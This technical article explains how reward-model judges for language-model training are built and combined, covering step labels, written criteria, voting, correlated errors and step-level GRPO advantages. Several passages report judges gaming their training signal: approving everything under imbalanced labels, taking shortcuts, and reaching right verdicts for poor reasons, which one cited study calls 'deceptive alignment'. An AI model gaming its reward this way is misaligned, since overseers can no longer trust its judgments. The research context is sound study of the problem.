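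To illustrate the last rule, suppose a chunk lowers $Q$ from 0.6 to 0.1. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-Q)^n$, so with $n = 4$ it falls from 0.97 to 0.34. With a weight of 1, the sum of the new $Q$ and this change is 0.1 − 0.63 = −0.53, so the chunk gets a negative label even though some continuations still succeed.

Labelling took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs with the larger policy, and training the judge took another five days. The labels describe solutions from one fixed policy, so they may fit less well as the policy being trained changes. This is one reason some systems keep training the judge alongside the policy.

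The judge receives the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk. It is prompted to write an analysis and then "Positive" or "Negative", depending on whether the new chunk contains an explicit error. This instruction doesn't quite match the labels, which measure how the chunk affects the chance of success. A valid but unhelpful chunk could be labeled negative, and the judge would then lose reward for answering "Positive" as its prompt instructs.

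The training labels were imbalanced, with 70.2% positive under the absolute rule for the smaller model, so a judge could earn most of the reward by always approving. Xiong and colleagues removed positive examples until the two classes were equal. The judge's verdicts also soon varied so little that all four on a step agreed. Groups of identical verdicts provide no training signal, and progress stopped after about 200 updates. To fix this, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.28, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become likelier.

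With the effective-reward labels, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench. The ratio rule gave 60.5 and the absolute rule 53.8. RL Tango's judge, whose training reward depended only on its verdict on the final answer, scored 43.9. Xiong and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the ratio labels:

| Version of the judge | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
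|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, but no written reasoning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, but only supervised training | 23.1 | – |
| Unbalanced labels | – | 47.9 |
| Supervised, with no written reasoning | 24.1 | 35.7 |

Reasoning helped the larger judge far more than the smaller one, presumably because the larger model already reasons better. The judge trained on unbalanced data lost 12.6 points and became biased towards approval, even though only 56.5% of the data were positive. Written reasoning did not help the smaller model without reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which did well with supervised training alone. One likely explanation is that those judges started from models already trained to reason at length, whereas StepWiser started from ordinary instruction-following models. This difference may also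 help explain why GenPRM scores higher than StepWiser.

The StepWiser judge was also useful outside the benchmark. When the 7-billion-parameter policy discarded every chunk the judge rejected and tried again, up to five times, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.3% to as much as 79.0%.

### A judge that writes its own criteria

Many requests have no final answer to check, and the qualities that matter vary from one request to another, as with a poem and a tax explanation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM that first writes criteria for the request, then criticises each response against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. It judges whole responses, and its training labels come from datasets of preferred answers.

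The criteria have to be good to improve a judge's accuracy. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without criteria and 75.9% with criteria it had written itself. When Liu and colleagues kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. The training is meant to make the judge more likely to write useful criteria.

Liu and colleagues trained their judge in two stages. In the first, the judge learned from sampled critiques that ranked the responses correctly, leaving out questions it always got right. For questions it kept getting wrong, they told it which response was best and asked for a critique. This produced more data, but the judge took shortcuts in some of these critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

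The second stage is GRPO. The judge gets +1 if it scores the best response strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. When it judges a single response, its score must match the label exactly. StepWiser uses 1 and 0 instead, but the advantages are the same after standardisation.

The finished judge averaged 69.9% accuracy across the benchmarks with one judgment per question. Without the written criteria, it scored 67.5%. Without the selected critiques from the first stage, reinforcement learning still raised its accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%. The finished judge improves further when it votes over many samples.

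### Right verdicts for bad reasons

StepWiser and DeepSeek-GRM base the reward on the judge's verdict, not its critique. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing is right half the time, and a judge that relies on length or formatting may do much better.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare how two OpenAI models judged the same pair of responses. A user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert preferred response B, partly because response A broke the limit and never mentioned the product's name. Both models also chose B. The larger one, o3, counted the characters and noticed the missing name. The smaller one, o3-mini, gave none of the expert's four reasons and instead cited B's emoji and its heading, which claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

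Wang and colleagues measured a judge's rationale consistency, which is the average share of human reasons that the judge also finds. They took human preferences that came with written explanations and had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons. Another model then matched these one to one with the judge's own reasons. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 although the two chose the preferred response about equally often.

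Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO on the reward

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The outcome part of the reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and a wrong verdict makes the whole reward zero. The rationale part is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them early. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. The share of its reasons that match is 1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third, so the rationale reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42, where 4 is the number of human reasons. If the second and third matched instead, it would be (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29. When every judgment in a group reaches the right verdict, differences in the reasons still produce non-zero advantages.

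The comparison judges were trained the same way but with only the outcome reward. Their reasoning got worse as their verdicts improved. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 before training to 0.21, while the combined reward raised it to 0.37. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under outcome-only training and was close to zero under the combined reward. The combined reward also led to better verdicts than the outcome reward alone, with averages over two benchmarks of 82.9% versus 76.8% for the smaller judge and 84.6% versus 80.3% for the larger. A policy trained with the larger combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the larger outcome-only judge.

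Rewarding only the judge's reasons failed because its verdicts stopped following from them. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that elsewhere means a model hiding its aims during training. Their experiments show poor reasoning but no evidence of hidden aims. Their method depends on human explanations, which are scarce.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, replace those explanations with a second model. Their judge, STEP-GRM, lists criteria, rates response A or B as better on each one or calls a tie, and then picks an overall winner. A separate checker receives the two responses and one criterion at a time, without the judge's other verdicts or overall choice, so it can't copy them. The checker's parameters stay fixed throughout.

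The reward is 1 for picking the right winner, plus the share of criteria on which the judge and the checker agree, plus up to 0.2 for correct formatting. Suppose a correctly formatted judgment picks the right winner, A, and rates A better on all five criteria, but the checker agrees on only two. The reward is 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.6, out of a possible 2.2. Unlike the product that Wang and colleagues use, this sum gives some credit for sound verdicts on the criteria even when the judge picks the wrong winner.

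To improve the criteria themselves, Chen and colleagues also show the judge a reference list during training. They compare how likely each token of its evaluation is with and without the list, and train the judge to favour the tokens that the list makes more likely. Once trained, the judge needs neither the list nor the checker.

They tested the judges against human feedback that the training had not used:

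| Training | Right winner | Match with human criteria | Right verdict on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Then outcome reward only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method without the checker | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| Full method without the reference list | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
| Full method | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

As in the earlier study, outcome-only training made the judge better at choosing the winner but made its reasoning worse. The checker did the most to correct individual verdicts, and the reference list did the most to improve the criteria. The effect on ordinary benchmarks was smaller. The 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 79.7% instead of 78.3%. A trained 4-billion-parameter checker worked better than an untrained 32-billion-parameter one. But the trained checker learned from evaluations written by the same large model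 that supplied the judge's first training examples, so the checker and the judge may share that model's mistakes.

Both studies compare whole responses. Training a step judge the same way would require human explanations for individual steps or a checker that can assess one aspect of a step at a time, because labels from continuations estimate whether a step helped but include no reasons.

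## Combining several judgments of the same step

Even a well-trained judge may give the same step +1 in one judgment and −1 in the next, because a language model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. In RLAnything, Wang and colleagues run the judge at a temperature of 0.8.

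An early difference in wording can change the rest of a judgment, including its score. Suppose an agent takes an unwashed cup to the shelf. A judgment that starts with "The agent needs to reach the shelf" may end in +1, while one that starts with "The cup must be clean first" will probably end in −1.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this variation by asking two OpenAI models which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question. Each model was perfectly consistent on more than a quarter of the questions, but on another quarter, over 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. The responses in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely, and their order changed between trials, which may explain some of the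 variation. A majority of 11 votes matched the majority of all 50 with 95% probability, although a stable verdict can still be wrong.

### Mean and majority

Averaging several judgments of a step preserves information about disagreement that a majority vote loses. If three judgments are +1, +1 and −1, the majority is +1 and the mean is 1/3. If all three are +1, the majority is still +1 but the mean is 1.

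RLAnything averages three votes and adds the mean to the outcome reward. In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues use the majority vote as the reward for personal assistants, and the outcome reward plus the mean for agents with checkable tasks. The personal assistants' judge can also vote 0, so three votes may split into +1, 0 and −1. The mean is then 0, but there is no majority, so the system needs a rule for ties.

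Extra votes also affect averaging and majority voting differently. Take a good step that the judge recognises as good 70% of the time. The expected mean is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for any number of votes. Extra votes only reduce the scatter around it, and if the votes are independent, the standard deviation falls from 0.92 with one vote to 0.53 with three and 0.24 with fifteen. The expected majority score rises from 0.4 with one vote to 0.57 with three and 0.90 with fifteen.

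This amplification does harm when the judge is usually wrong about a step. If it recognises a good step only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three judgments is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of fifteen only 21%. The expected mean of the judgments stays at −0.2, a mild penalty, while the expected majority score approaches −1 as votes are added.

A system can average probabilities instead of counting votes. For GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues sample several rationales for a step, average the probability of "Yes" after each, and accept the step if the average is at least 0.5. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57 and the step passes, although "No" is more likely after two of the three rationales.

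Good evidence supports averaging scores, though it comes from single judgments of whole responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted average of all possible scores. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. One reason is that the most likely score often produces ties. On a nine-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely score was the same for both responses in 35% of pairs, and the average picked the better response in 69% of those.

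Written reasoning made this method less useful. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the typical spread of its score probabilities fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is largely settled by the time a judge finishes reasoning, so the probabilities from one judgment provide little information about the scores other reasoning would have produced. Sampling several judgments recovers some of that information.

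### Summing scores and rating the judgments

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own criteria, which can differ between judgments, and scores whole responses from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues combine judgments by adding up each response's scores. If response A gets 7, 6 and 8 and response B gets 7, 8 and 5, A wins by 21 to 20, although they tied on the first judgment and each won one of the others. Sums and averages give the same ranking when every response has the same number of scores. The researchers shuffle the responses beforehand so that none benefits from its position.

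A plain sum counts every judgment equally, including those that rest on poor criteria or careless criticism. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a scalar reward model they call a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment identifies the best response. They trained it on DeepSeek-GRM's own judgments, labeled as right or wrong. The system sums only the half of the judgments that the meta reward model rates highest.

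| Method | 1 judgment | 8 judgments | 32 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all scores | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Sum of the better-rated half | – | 72.0% | 72.8% |

These figures are average accuracy over several benchmarks. Going from one judgment to eight at a temperature of 0.5 adds 2.7 points, but this overstates the benefit of voting because a single judgment at temperature zero already scores 69.9%. Eight votes improve on that by only 0.7 points, and another 24 votes add 0.4.

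The second model helps more. Of 32 judgments, the one it rated highest was right 71.5% of the time, more often than the sum of all 32. The model does better because its training labels give it information that the votes don't contain. But this method requires a second model the same size as the judge, and labelled data to train it.

### Independent votes and shared errors

The usual argument for voting assumes that errors are independent. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right when all three votes are right or exactly two are, which has probability

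$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

With fifteen votes, the majority is right 95% of the time. With enough votes, it would almost never be wrong.

Errors in judgments sampled from one model aren't independent, because the samples share the model's knowledge and misconceptions. Suppose a judge model wrongly treats turning on the tap as a requirement for washing a cup. If the agent washes a cup without first turning on the tap, nearly every judgment will give the washing step −1. A majority vote of fifteen will give the same score, because voting only removes errors that vary between samples.

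Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, model this by giving the judge a different chance $q$ of being right on each item. They draw $q$ from a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1, with parameters $ps$ and $(1-p)s$. Here $p$ is the judge's overall accuracy, $s = 1/\rho - 1$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. At $\rho = 0$ the judge is equally reliable on every item. At $\rho = 1$ it is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest. For a judge that is right 70% of the time overall, the model gives:

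| Correlation of errors | Majority of 3 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 95.0% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 79.6% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.7% |

Yang and colleagues measured correlations about as high as the highest in this table, or higher. They sampled judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading pairs of responses. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Predictions of majority-vote accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while the beta model's predictions were off by 0.8. On a second dataset, the errors were 9.3 and 0.4 points.

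The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Since a single vote was right less than half the time, taking the majority of five independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43%. These judges compared whole responses, so the correlations between votes may be different for judges of steps.

Using several different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

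$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

For $k = 9$ models the result is about 2.2, and adding more similar models could not raise it above $1/\bar\phi \approx 2.6$. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while the prediction for independent votes was about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

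More sophisticated methods for weighting the nine models closed at most 11% of the gap, even when given the right answers. Liu and colleagues' second model may have helped more because it rates individual judgments, while these methods weight each model by its general reliability.

Other studies also found that models share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten possible three-model panels judged whether answers were correct with 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single model.

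RLAnything takes three votes from one model. If the correlation between those votes were 0.7, they would be equivalent to 1.25 independent votes, and the second and third would add little information for the compute they use.

### Larger gains in finding mathematical errors

Voting has worked better on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution. GenPRM gained about 5 points from using eight judgments per step instead of one. In *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025), a judge called FlexiVe gained 4 to 6 points on each of the benchmark's four problem sets when it went from two judgments to four, using about twice as many tokens. On the hardest set, its score rose from 71.3 to 76.9. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, since any disagreement between two judgments is a tie.

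Small improvements in accuracy per step also produce larger gains on ProcessBench, because a judge must get every step right to accept a sound solution. Suppose a judge is right about each step 95% of the time and a sound solution has ten steps. If its errors are independent, it accepts the whole solution 60% of the time. Taking the majority of three judgments raises the accuracy per step to 99.3% and the acceptance rate to 93%. In policy training each step has its own reward, so the same vote raises the accuracy of the rewards by only about four points.

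Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that voting helped their judge, GenRM. It did better on mathematics problems with two sampled rationales than with a single rationale written at temperature zero. These results suggest that many errors in checking mathematics are random slips, such as a miscalculation in one rationale, which voting across several samples can correct.

### RLAnything's guarantee

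In RLAnything, Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about what voting can achieve. It concerns the same step number in a successful and a failed trajectory. The judge votes $m$ times on each of these two steps, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the probability that the step from the successful trajectory gets the higher mean vote.

Let $p_+$ be the rate of +1 votes on steps from successful trajectories and $p_-$ the rate of −1 votes on steps from failed ones, and let $\mu = p_+ + p_-$. A judge that always votes +1 has $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$, so $\mu = 1$. Random guessing also gives 1, so $\mu$ exceeds 1 only if the votes distinguish successes from failures. Theorem 1 states that $\mathcal{A}$ approaches 1 as $m$ grows if and only if $\mu > 1$, and that in this case

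$$\mathcal{A} \ge 1 - e^{-m(\mu-1)^2/4}.$$

The proof pairs each vote on one step with a vote on the other. The difference within a pair is 2, 0 or −2, with an average of $2(\mu-1)$. If that average is positive, the sum of many independent differences is very likely to be positive. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that such a sum is far from its expected value, gives the bound.

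The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of votes. At $m = 3$, the number used in the experiments, it can't exceed $1 - e^{-0.75} \approx 53\%$. It reaches that value only at $\mu = 2$, where the judge approves every step of every successful attempt and rejects every step of every failed one. A good judge of steps shouldn't do this, because failed attempts contain good steps. At $\mu = 1.4$, the guarantee is only 11% with three votes, and reaching 95% takes 75 votes.

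The weakness comes partly from the bound itself. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality has 2 instead of 4 in the exponent, which reduces the number of votes from 75 to 38. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are both 0.7 and all votes are independent, the exact value of $\mathcal{A}$ is 74% with three votes and 95% with ten.

RLAnything's judges probably started with a lower $\mu$. Before joint training, the ALFWorld judge's step scores predicted the outcome with 59.6% accuracy. If single votes were that accurate for both successes and failures, $\mu$ would be about 1.19. The guarantee would then be 3% with three votes, and raising it to 95% would take more than 300.

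The assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the size of the bound. The proof treats $p_+$ and $p_-$ as fixed rates that apply to every step, but a real judge is more accurate on some steps than others. In an extreme case, the judge always votes +1 on 70% of the steps from successes and always −1 on the other 30%, with the reverse for failures. Then $\mu$ is still 1.4, but repeated votes on a step are identical. The step from the success gets the higher mean only when the judge is right about both steps, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 whether it votes three times or 75. So when votes share errors, $\mu > 1$ doesn't ensure that more votes will lead to the right ranking.

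### Training labels from votes

A developer can also use voting only to prepare a judge's training data, then use the trained judge with a single call. *ScalePRM* does this for mathematics without using the correct answers. One model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked every solution 16 times. Each check contained a verdict on every step and a final verdict on the solution.

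The researchers compared two ways of choosing one of the 16 checks as a training example. The first finds the majority final verdict and picks a random check that agrees with it. The second finds the majority judgment on each step and picks a random check that matches all of them.

Suppose 12 of the 16 checks reject a solution. Nine blame only step 3, three blame only step 2, and the remaining four accept every step. A majority vote on the final verdict rejects the solution, but the chosen check still has a one-in-four chance of blaming step 2. With a separate majority vote on each step, step 2 passes by 13 votes to 3 and step 3 fails by 9 to 7, so the chosen check must blame step 3.

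*ScalePRM* trained judges on each set of labels, and they got the following F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of the training labels | Judge that gives verdicts directly | Judge that writes reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Majority on the final verdict | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

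Voting on each step gave the best results, but a majority vote on the final verdict alone produced most of the improvement over a single check. It accounted for 2.7 of the 3.6 points gained by the direct judge and 5.2 of the 5.9 gained by the reasoning judge. Giving the checking model the correct answer helped less than voting on steps, because the model tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound steps when the answer was wrong.

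The researchers also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The gain doesn't require a large checking model, since voting with a 14-billion-parameter model, the same size as the trained judge, raised the direct judge's score from 61.8 to 65.1.

Rewarding a policy directly for agreement among its own answers is riskier than voting on labels before training, and in *ScalePRM*'s experiments, training this way eventually collapsed. Voting beforehand avoids this feedback, but if most of the 16 checks make the same error, it still enters the training data and the new judge learns it as a correct verdict.

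## Policy advantages from comparing trajectories at the same step

A judge's votes affect the policy only once the training system turns them into advantages. RLAnything computes each step's reward by adding the attempt's outcome to the judge's mean vote on that step, then compares it with the rewards at the same step number in other attempts at the same task. OpenClaw-RL does the same for agents whose tasks have an automatic check. This method needs no value model and no extra attempts, but it treats the fifth step of one attempt as comparable with the fifth step of another.

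### From votes to an update

In RLAnything, the policy makes eight attempts at each task. An automatic check gives each trajectory $\tau$ an outcome reward $O_\tau$, which is +1 for success and −1 for failure. The judge then votes three times on every step. If $v_{\tau,i}$ is the mean of the votes on step $i$, the reward of that step is

$$R_{\tau,i} = O_\tau + \lambda\, v_{\tau,i}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 by default. The system then standardises the rewards for step $i$ across all the task's trajectories to get the step's advantage in each one. Every token that the policy wrote at that step, in both the reasoning and the command, gets this advantage. The update uses GRPO's clipped objective, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.01$.

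Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the cup task, and the judge votes as follows on step 3:

| Attempt | Outcome | Votes | Mean vote | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from outcomes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 2 | +1.34 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +1, −1, −1 | −1/3 | 2/3 | +0.45 | +1 |
| C | −1 | +1, +1, −1 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −0.45 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.34 | −1 |

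The rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. In attempt B, the agent might have opened the fridge for no reason. In attempt C, it might have washed the cup and later left it on the table. The votes reduce B's credit for the fridge and C's blame for the washing, but neither advantage changes sign. Training still makes the pointless step more likely and the useful one less likely, but less than half as strongly.

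Subtracting the mean also removes any uniform bias in the judge. If a harsher judge lowered every mean vote at step 3 by the same amount, the advantages would stay the same. A judge that rejects far too many steps can therefore still be useful, as long as it rejects good steps less often than bad ones.

### How much the votes can change

A mean vote lies between −1 and 1, so with the default weight $\lambda = 1$, a step from a successful attempt has a reward between 0 and 2, and a step from a failed attempt has one between −2 and 0. The votes can cancel the outcome's contribution to the reward, but they can't rank a step from a failed attempt above one from a successful attempt unless $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

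The same four attempts show the effect:

| $\lambda$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | +1.14 | +0.84 | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| 1 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| 4 | +1.41 | −0.09 | +0.09 | −1.41 |

At 1/4, the advantages are close to those from outcomes alone. At 4, the votes mostly determine them, and the advantage for washing in the failed attempt becomes positive.

Wang and colleagues tried these three weights in ALFWorld, with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 14-billion-parameter judge. They trained the judge too, but kept the weight in its own reward at 1. After 100 training updates, the policy's accuracy was 48.0% at $\lambda = 1/4$, 54.1% at 1 and 53.3% at 4. Each figure is an average over the last three evaluations, which were themselves averaged over three runs. ALFWorld's test sets have about 140 tasks, so the gap between 1 and 4 is roughly one task and could easily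 be chance. The gap between 1/4 and 1 is eight or nine tasks, which suggests that the policy benefits from votes strong enough to offset the outcome.

### When every attempt has the same outcome

With outcome rewards alone, the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The judge's votes on individual steps make such groups informative. Suppose all four attempts at the cup task fail, but at step 4 one agent washes the cup while the other three go back to rooms they have already searched. If the judge approves the washing in all three votes and rejects each of the other steps in all three, the rewards are 0, −2, −2 and −2. The washing gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, so the policy can learn to wash the cup before it has ever completed the task. This matters most for difficult tasks, where groups with no successes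 are common.

The same arithmetic can turn a judging mistake into a strong training signal. Suppose all four attempts succeed with equally good steps, but the judge mistakenly gives −1 in one of its twelve votes. The mean votes are 1, 1, 1 and 1/3, so the rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 4/3. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which is only 0.29, gives the first three steps advantages of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73.

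Three dissenting votes on that step would have had the same effect as one. The rewards would be 2, 2, 2 and 0, and the advantages would still be +0.58 for the first three steps and −1.73 for the fourth, because standardisation removes the difference between one dissenting vote and a unanimous rejection. Without the division by the standard deviation, the fourth step would get −0.5 for one dissenting vote and −1.5 for three.

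In a group of eight, the size that RLAnything uses, a step that scores below seven equally scored steps gets −2.65, the most negative advantage that standardisation can produce. One wrong vote can therefore trigger the largest possible penalty. Wrong votes would also be common. If the judge wrongly rejects a good step 5% of the time and its votes are independent, 71% of groups with eight good steps contain at least one wrong vote among the 24. If the three votes on a step always agree, the share falls to 34%, but each error is then a unanimous rejection.

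Random errors affect all kinds of good steps equally often, so they cancel out over many groups and slow learning without biasing it. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a judge scores longer reasoning slightly higher, then length may be the only thing that separates the steps' scores in a group of equally successful attempts. Training would then reward length as strongly as it rewards success in other groups.

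Lowering $\lambda$ doesn't help here. When all outcomes are equal, $\lambda$ scales the differences between rewards and the rewards' standard deviation equally, so it cancels out. Ignoring the small constant that implementations add to the denominator, $\lambda = 0.01$ would still give the fourth step an advantage of −1.73. So if the low accuracy at $\lambda = 1/4$ in the experiment was not chance, it came from groups with mixed outcomes, since $\lambda$ makes no difference in the others.

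A majority vote would help more. The votes +1, +1 and −1 would count as +1, so all four rewards would be 2 and the advantages would be zero. But a lone objection would also have no effect when it was justified.

### Equal step numbers, different situations

At step 1, all attempts at a task start from the same situation, so comparing them is fair. They diverge from step 2 onwards, and by step 5 one agent may be at the sink with the cup while another is still looking for it.

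In *Back to the Definition*, Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that standardising at equal step numbers is systematically biased, because an advantage should compare an action with the average result of acting from the same situation, and the group's mean mixes results from several situations. They add that the error grows as trajectories become more diverse. *RTPO* (2026) contains a similar analysis, in which the error can equal or exceed a step's true advantage.

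To illustrate the problem, suppose that at step 5 half the agents are at the sink with the cup and succeed 90% of the time on average, while the other half are still searching and succeed 10% of the time. In both groups, half the commands are sensible and raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points, while the other half are pointless and lower it by 5.

| Situation | Command | Chance of success | Minus the average for that situation | Minus the average for step 5 |
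|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the sink | Sensible | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| At the sink | Pointless | 0.85 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| Searching | Sensible | 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.35 |
| Searching | Pointless | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

Same-step grouping with outcomes alone (the last column) rewards the pointless command at the sink and penalises the sensible search, so its numbers are badly wrong as estimates of how good each command was.

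Comparisons between steps with different histories may still push the policy in the right direction on average. *ProCredit* (2026) defends them on the grounds that the other trajectories do not depend on the action in question, so their mean is a valid baseline. GRPO can subtract a group mean for the same reason. At the sink, the sensible command still scores 0.10 more than the pointless one. If a single parameter controls the choice between them, as in the earlier two-command example, the updates are +0.225 and −0.175. They average +0.025, which is the update the right baseline for the sink would give every time.

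One side is describing the advantage of an individual step, which is biased, and the other is describing the average update, which need not be. The poor baseline adds noise, because updates of around 0.2 in opposite directions have to cancel to leave 0.025, and with eight attempts per task they often won't.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, derive the size of this noise for agents that hold conversations. Compared with a baseline that gives the true expected reward $V(s_i)$ of each situation $s_i$, a cruder baseline $b_i$ adds approximately

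$$\Delta = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert U_i \rVert^2\,(V(s_i) - b_i)^2\big]$$

to the variance of the update, where $U_i$ is the gradient for the action at step $i$. The extra variance is zero only if the baseline is right in every situation that affects the gradient. Longer trajectories have more terms in the sum, so the total can grow with length. The derivation treats the noise at different steps as uncorrelated.

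SocialRL's version of GRPO uses one mean for all turns of all conversations in the group, adjusted for how many turns remain. RLAnything's separate mean for each step number should fit better because it accounts for how rewards change during a task, but it still ignores differences between situations at the same step. In SocialRL's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO, whose value model estimates a baseline for each situation, achieved its conversational goals 9.9 percentage points more often than one trained with GRPO on the same rewards. This result shows that the choice of baseline can matter a good deal in practice, but it doesn't measure the error of same-step grouping.

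Votes can make the comparison fairer, because the judge assesses each step in the situation where it was taken. In the sink example, outcomes of +1 and −1 give the four commands average rewards of +0.9, +0.7, −0.7 and −0.9, in the order of the table. Adding a perfectly accurate vote changes these to +1.9, −0.3, +0.3 and −1.9. The mean is still 0, but both sensible commands are now above it and both pointless ones are below. Real judges make mistakes, so their correction will be smaller.

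### The case for grouping by step number

The obvious remedy is to compare only actions taken from the same situation. One way is to return to every intermediate situation and try other actions from there. With eight trajectories of 30 steps, trying seven alternatives at every step would take more than 1,600 extra continuations per task, and Yao and colleagues consider this approach too computationally demanding for long tasks. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses less computation by looking for situations that recur among the existing trajectories.

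In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues group steps by their number in the trajectory and report that this works well in their experiments. They rejected grouping by situation because states in real environments, such as a computer's terminal, are hard to cluster. Two agents may have done equivalent work but have different file names, command histories and error messages on the screen.

Other work confirms that matching is difficult. According to *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), when two agents reach the same location by different routes, their situations can be similar but described in different words. An exact match then fails, and a looser one treats near and distant matches alike. A step with no match gets no step-level signal, as *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, because there is nothing to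 compare it with. Same-step grouping nearly always gives a step something to be compared with, at least early in a task.

The argument is stronger for terminals than for ALFWorld, where the game describes a limited set of rooms and objects in standard phrases, so identical situations recur more often. It also concerns only how difficult the alternative is, not how much error same-step grouping introduces. Neither RLAnything nor OpenClaw-RL includes an experiment that keeps the rewards the same and changes only the grouping, so their results support combining votes and outcomes more directly than they support the grouping.

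### What happens as trajectories end

Trajectories differ in length, because an agent may finish early or use up all its steps. In the step-level GRPO formula that Yao and colleagues criticise, the group at each step contains only the trajectories that reach that step. RLAnything's algorithm also allows different lengths and has no separate rule for trajectories that have ended, so its groups presumably also shrink as trajectories end.

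Shrinking changes the advantages even if the quality of the steps stays the same. Take eight attempts, four of which succeed. Three of the successes finish by step 10 and the last one at step 25, while the failures run to the limit of 40. Considering outcomes alone:

- **At step 5**, all eight attempts are in the group. Each success gets +1 and each failure −1.
- **At step 20**, one success and four failures remain. The success gets +2 and each failure −0.5.
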